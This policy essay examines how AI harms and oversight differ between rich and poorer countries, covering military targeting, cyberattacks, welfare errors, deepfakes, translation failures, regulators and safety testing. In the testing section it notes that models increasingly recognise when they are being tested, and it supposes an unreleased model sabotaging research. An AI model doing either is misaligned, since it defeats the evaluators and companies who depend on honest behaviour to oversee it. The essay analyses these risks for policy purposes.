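The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people could have worked at once and some targets could have been prepared in advance.

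One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab, but it is not established that AI was to blame. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

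The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. If the company that built the model doesn't know, its usual monitoring can't be relied on to detect failures in military use.

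This case fits the idea that rich countries deploy first, since few others could afford such a system. But one war is weak evidence about military AI in general. A poorer country fighting for survival might adopt cheaper systems quickly and accept more risk.

### Critical infrastructure

AI can put infrastructure operators at risk even if they don't use it, because attackers can use it to find flaws in the ordinary software that runs their networks. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of that evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses.

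In April 2026, AI developers began working with large technology and financial companies to find security flaws in software before attackers did. According to the UN panel, advanced models found many within weeks, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The web browser Firefox received 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20–30 a month in 2025. The developers gave only selected organisations access to these models.

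Anyone who uses the software can benefit from the fixes if they install them, including a water company in a country with no access to the models. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so an operator with old equipment and few technical staff could be in more danger after the fix is published than before. The first organisations to use AI for defence are therefore likely to be in different countries from the organisations that suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

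### Public services

Governments in lower-income countries already use AI in work where mistakes can be serious. The World Bank finds that they use it mainly to support decisions, analyse maps and satellite data, and give early warnings. They rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which estimates things like who is poor or where a flood will occur, rather than on the generative AI behind chatbots.

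Some of these systems are large. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for eye damage from diabetes, according to the UN panel. In Brazil, a research project has mapped 535 uses of facial recognition in public security. AI-assisted systems also track food security in more than 90 countries, and aid agencies have used forecasts to send help before a crisis in at least 12 countries. Poorer countries will be among the first to use AI to predict hunger because most hunger occurs there.

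Even a simple system can do severe harm. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her right to subsidised grain because a government's AI system had confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later traced thousands of wrongful exclusions to flawed decisions made with the system. Rich countries make similar mistakes. In the Netherlands, false AI-driven accusations of benefit fraud affected 26,000 parents and led the government to resign, though the Dutch families probably had more to fall back on than the widow did.

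### Does it start in rich countries?

Rich countries are most likely to adopt AI first for uses that replace expensive workers. Automating an engineer's job saves far more money in Seattle than in Lilongwe, and a firm in Seattle is more likely to have the data, software and managers to make it work. Rich countries also have more computing power, which gives them a further advantage in AI research because it needs enormous amounts.

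The United Arab Emirates is first in Microsoft's ranking, which shows that a country can use a lot of AI without building the leading models. But it is a high-income country, so its position is weak evidence about whether poor countries can go first. A high share of chatbot users also doesn't mean that a country's hospitals or power stations use AI.

Predictive AI in public services is a better counterexample. It often costs little to run centrally, and the alternative may be no service at all. The World Bank also finds that public administration has more tasks suited to generative AI than other sectors do, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so governments there could adopt it early too.

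Misuse fits the claim least well, because one person can cause harm in a country where almost nobody uses AI. The UN panel reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. It also cites an estimate that people have made sexual deepfakes from images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South. Many of the perpetrators may live in the same countries as the children, which would show that this kind of harm requires little local adoption.

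AI persuasion can spread in a similar way. In experiments, additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and developers could train small open models to match the leading ones. One model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters' views by up to 25 percentage points in a laboratory. Showing that AI has changed the result of a real election is much harder, and experts disagree about the commonly cited cases.

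The UN panel argues that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it relies on foreign software and has weaker defences. This is plausible, but we can't infer from greater vulnerability how many of the victims live there, because rich countries have more money to steal and more systems to attack.

The claim seems right for AI research and probably for autonomous agents in firms. It is doubtful for public services, and wrong as a guide to where people are safe from AI.

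### How much late adopters can learn

A country that adopts AI later can learn from other countries' mistakes. The World Bank suggests that developing countries act as "fast followers" on regulation, looking at what has worked elsewhere and adapting it. They could do the same with AI systems. A health ministry that read about the Kenyan clinics, for example, would know to check whether clinicians were ignoring the AI's warnings.

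Firms in middle-income countries may be a few years behind American firms in using software agents, but people there started using chatbots within months, and scammers can start even sooner. The lag therefore gives governments some time to prepare for AI in hospitals and offices, but almost none to prepare for misuse.

Lessons can also go out of date. Developers withdraw old models, so a country two years behind will often be using a different version from the one that caused an incident. That country can still learn that doctors need time to read warnings, or that people need a way to appeal, but a list of the old model's errors will be much less useful.

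Some types of failure may also not show up in rich countries. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". English-speaking patients would not encounter these errors. The UN panel also finds that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards against misuse may not suit local habits. For example, a filter trained on American bank fraud might miss a scam that uses mobile money.

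Some simple statistics show why a good record in one language is poor evidence about another. If a serious failure occurs with probability $p$ each time someone uses a system, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent uses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. Suppose, as an invented example, that people have used a medical chatbot 3 million times in English and 3,000 times in Tigrinya without a known serious failure. The English record suggests a failure rate below one in a million. The Tigrinya record can rule out only rates above one in a thousand. Combining the two would make the chatbot look very safe, because nearly all the data would be English.

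Even the weaker conclusion assumes that somebody notices every failure. That is less likely if the people reviewing conversations don't speak the language, or if patients have nowhere to complain. Users in emerging economies may also be less suspicious of AI. In a 47-country survey cited by the World Bank, 57% of people in those economies trusted it, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

### Weaker regulators

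Regulators in poorer countries have less money to investigate what goes wrong. The World Bank reports that 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Government guidelines for generative AI are also rare in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

Enforcement is weak in many richer countries too. In a World Bank assessment of 53 economies, countries in every income group, including those with good laws on paper, fell short of the minimum practices needed to enforce data protection rules. Italy's regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022, but has not managed to enforce the fine or get the data deleted.

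A smaller market also has less power over a foreign company. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for violating consumer and privacy laws, and Meta said it might leave the country. The same threat would be less believable in the United States or the European Union, where Meta would lose far more revenue by leaving.

Regulators in poorer countries can still act quickly in obvious cases. Kenya suspended Worldcoin's iris-scanning scheme in 2023 over privacy concerns. In January 2026 the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make nonconsensual sexual content. It lifted the ban five days later, after xAI added safeguards. Blocking a product requires much less expertise than finding out whether a medical model makes more mistakes in Tagalog, but it works only for problems that somebody has already noticed.

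### Where to test, monitor and report

Experts disagree about where to concentrate safety work, partly because they worry about different harms. Bengio and colleagues focus on risks from the most capable models, which suggests testing inside the few companies that build them. They also warn that testing before release has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these efforts remain voluntary.

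The UN panel wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings. Under this approach, a model that performed well in an American hospital would need new tests before an Ethiopian clinic used it. The panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes to help build the expertise for this. Local tests can change which product a government should buy. In one national health app, an AI assistant grounded in local conditions was 93% accurate at deciding what care patients needed first, while a comparable foreign system was 85% accurate.

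The World Bank puts more emphasis on what governments can afford. It advises countries with little regulatory capacity to start with their existing laws and international voluntary standards, and warns against copying rules they can't enforce. Supervised trials of new products, known as regulatory sandboxes, can help officials learn, but similar trials in finance have cost from about $25,000 to over $1 million each. The World Bank also recommends rechecking systems regularly, since their accuracy can fall as conditions change.

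In his foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. On this view, concentrating all the expertise in the countries that build AI would be a safety problem.

These approaches are mostly compatible because different risks are visible in different places. A clinic in Nairobi can't find out whether an unreleased model is sabotaging research in San Francisco. Outside evaluators need access to the company to do that, and METR's experience suggests they also need more freedom to publish. Those evaluators are unlikely to discover that a translation tool confuses antibiotics with insecticides in Tigrinya. For finding such errors, a few thousand realistic local cases, checked by people who speak the language, would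 be a better use of money than another general benchmark.

Monitoring after release depends on who runs the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse in every country at once if it has reviewers for enough languages. It can't do this for an open-weight model that a hospital or a criminal runs independently. A government that uses open models therefore gains control over its data but takes on more of the monitoring.

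Incident reporting needs to cover harm to people who never used the system, such as the widow who lost her grain or someone cheated by an AI-written message. The European Union will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. However, it has postponed most of its rules for these systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into other products. Industry had argued the rules were hurting competitiveness, while more than 40 civil society groups criticised the changes for weakening people's rights. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases, but a failure that nobody recognises or writes about is unlikely to appear in them.

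Countries could share more of this work. Data protection authorities already cooperate across borders, and those in Australia and Britain investigated Clearview AI together. Trade agreements can hinder it, because a growing number limit governments' ability to demand a product's source code. The World Bank advises negotiators to keep an exception for enforcing the law.

Many of the countries that would benefit most from cooperation have little say in how it works. According to a count cited by the World Bank, 118 countries took part in none of seven international AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. They included 92 of the 108 countries in the UN's African and Asia-Pacific groups, but none of the 29 in its Western group. The UN process is open to all of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report in time for talks in New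 York in May 2027.
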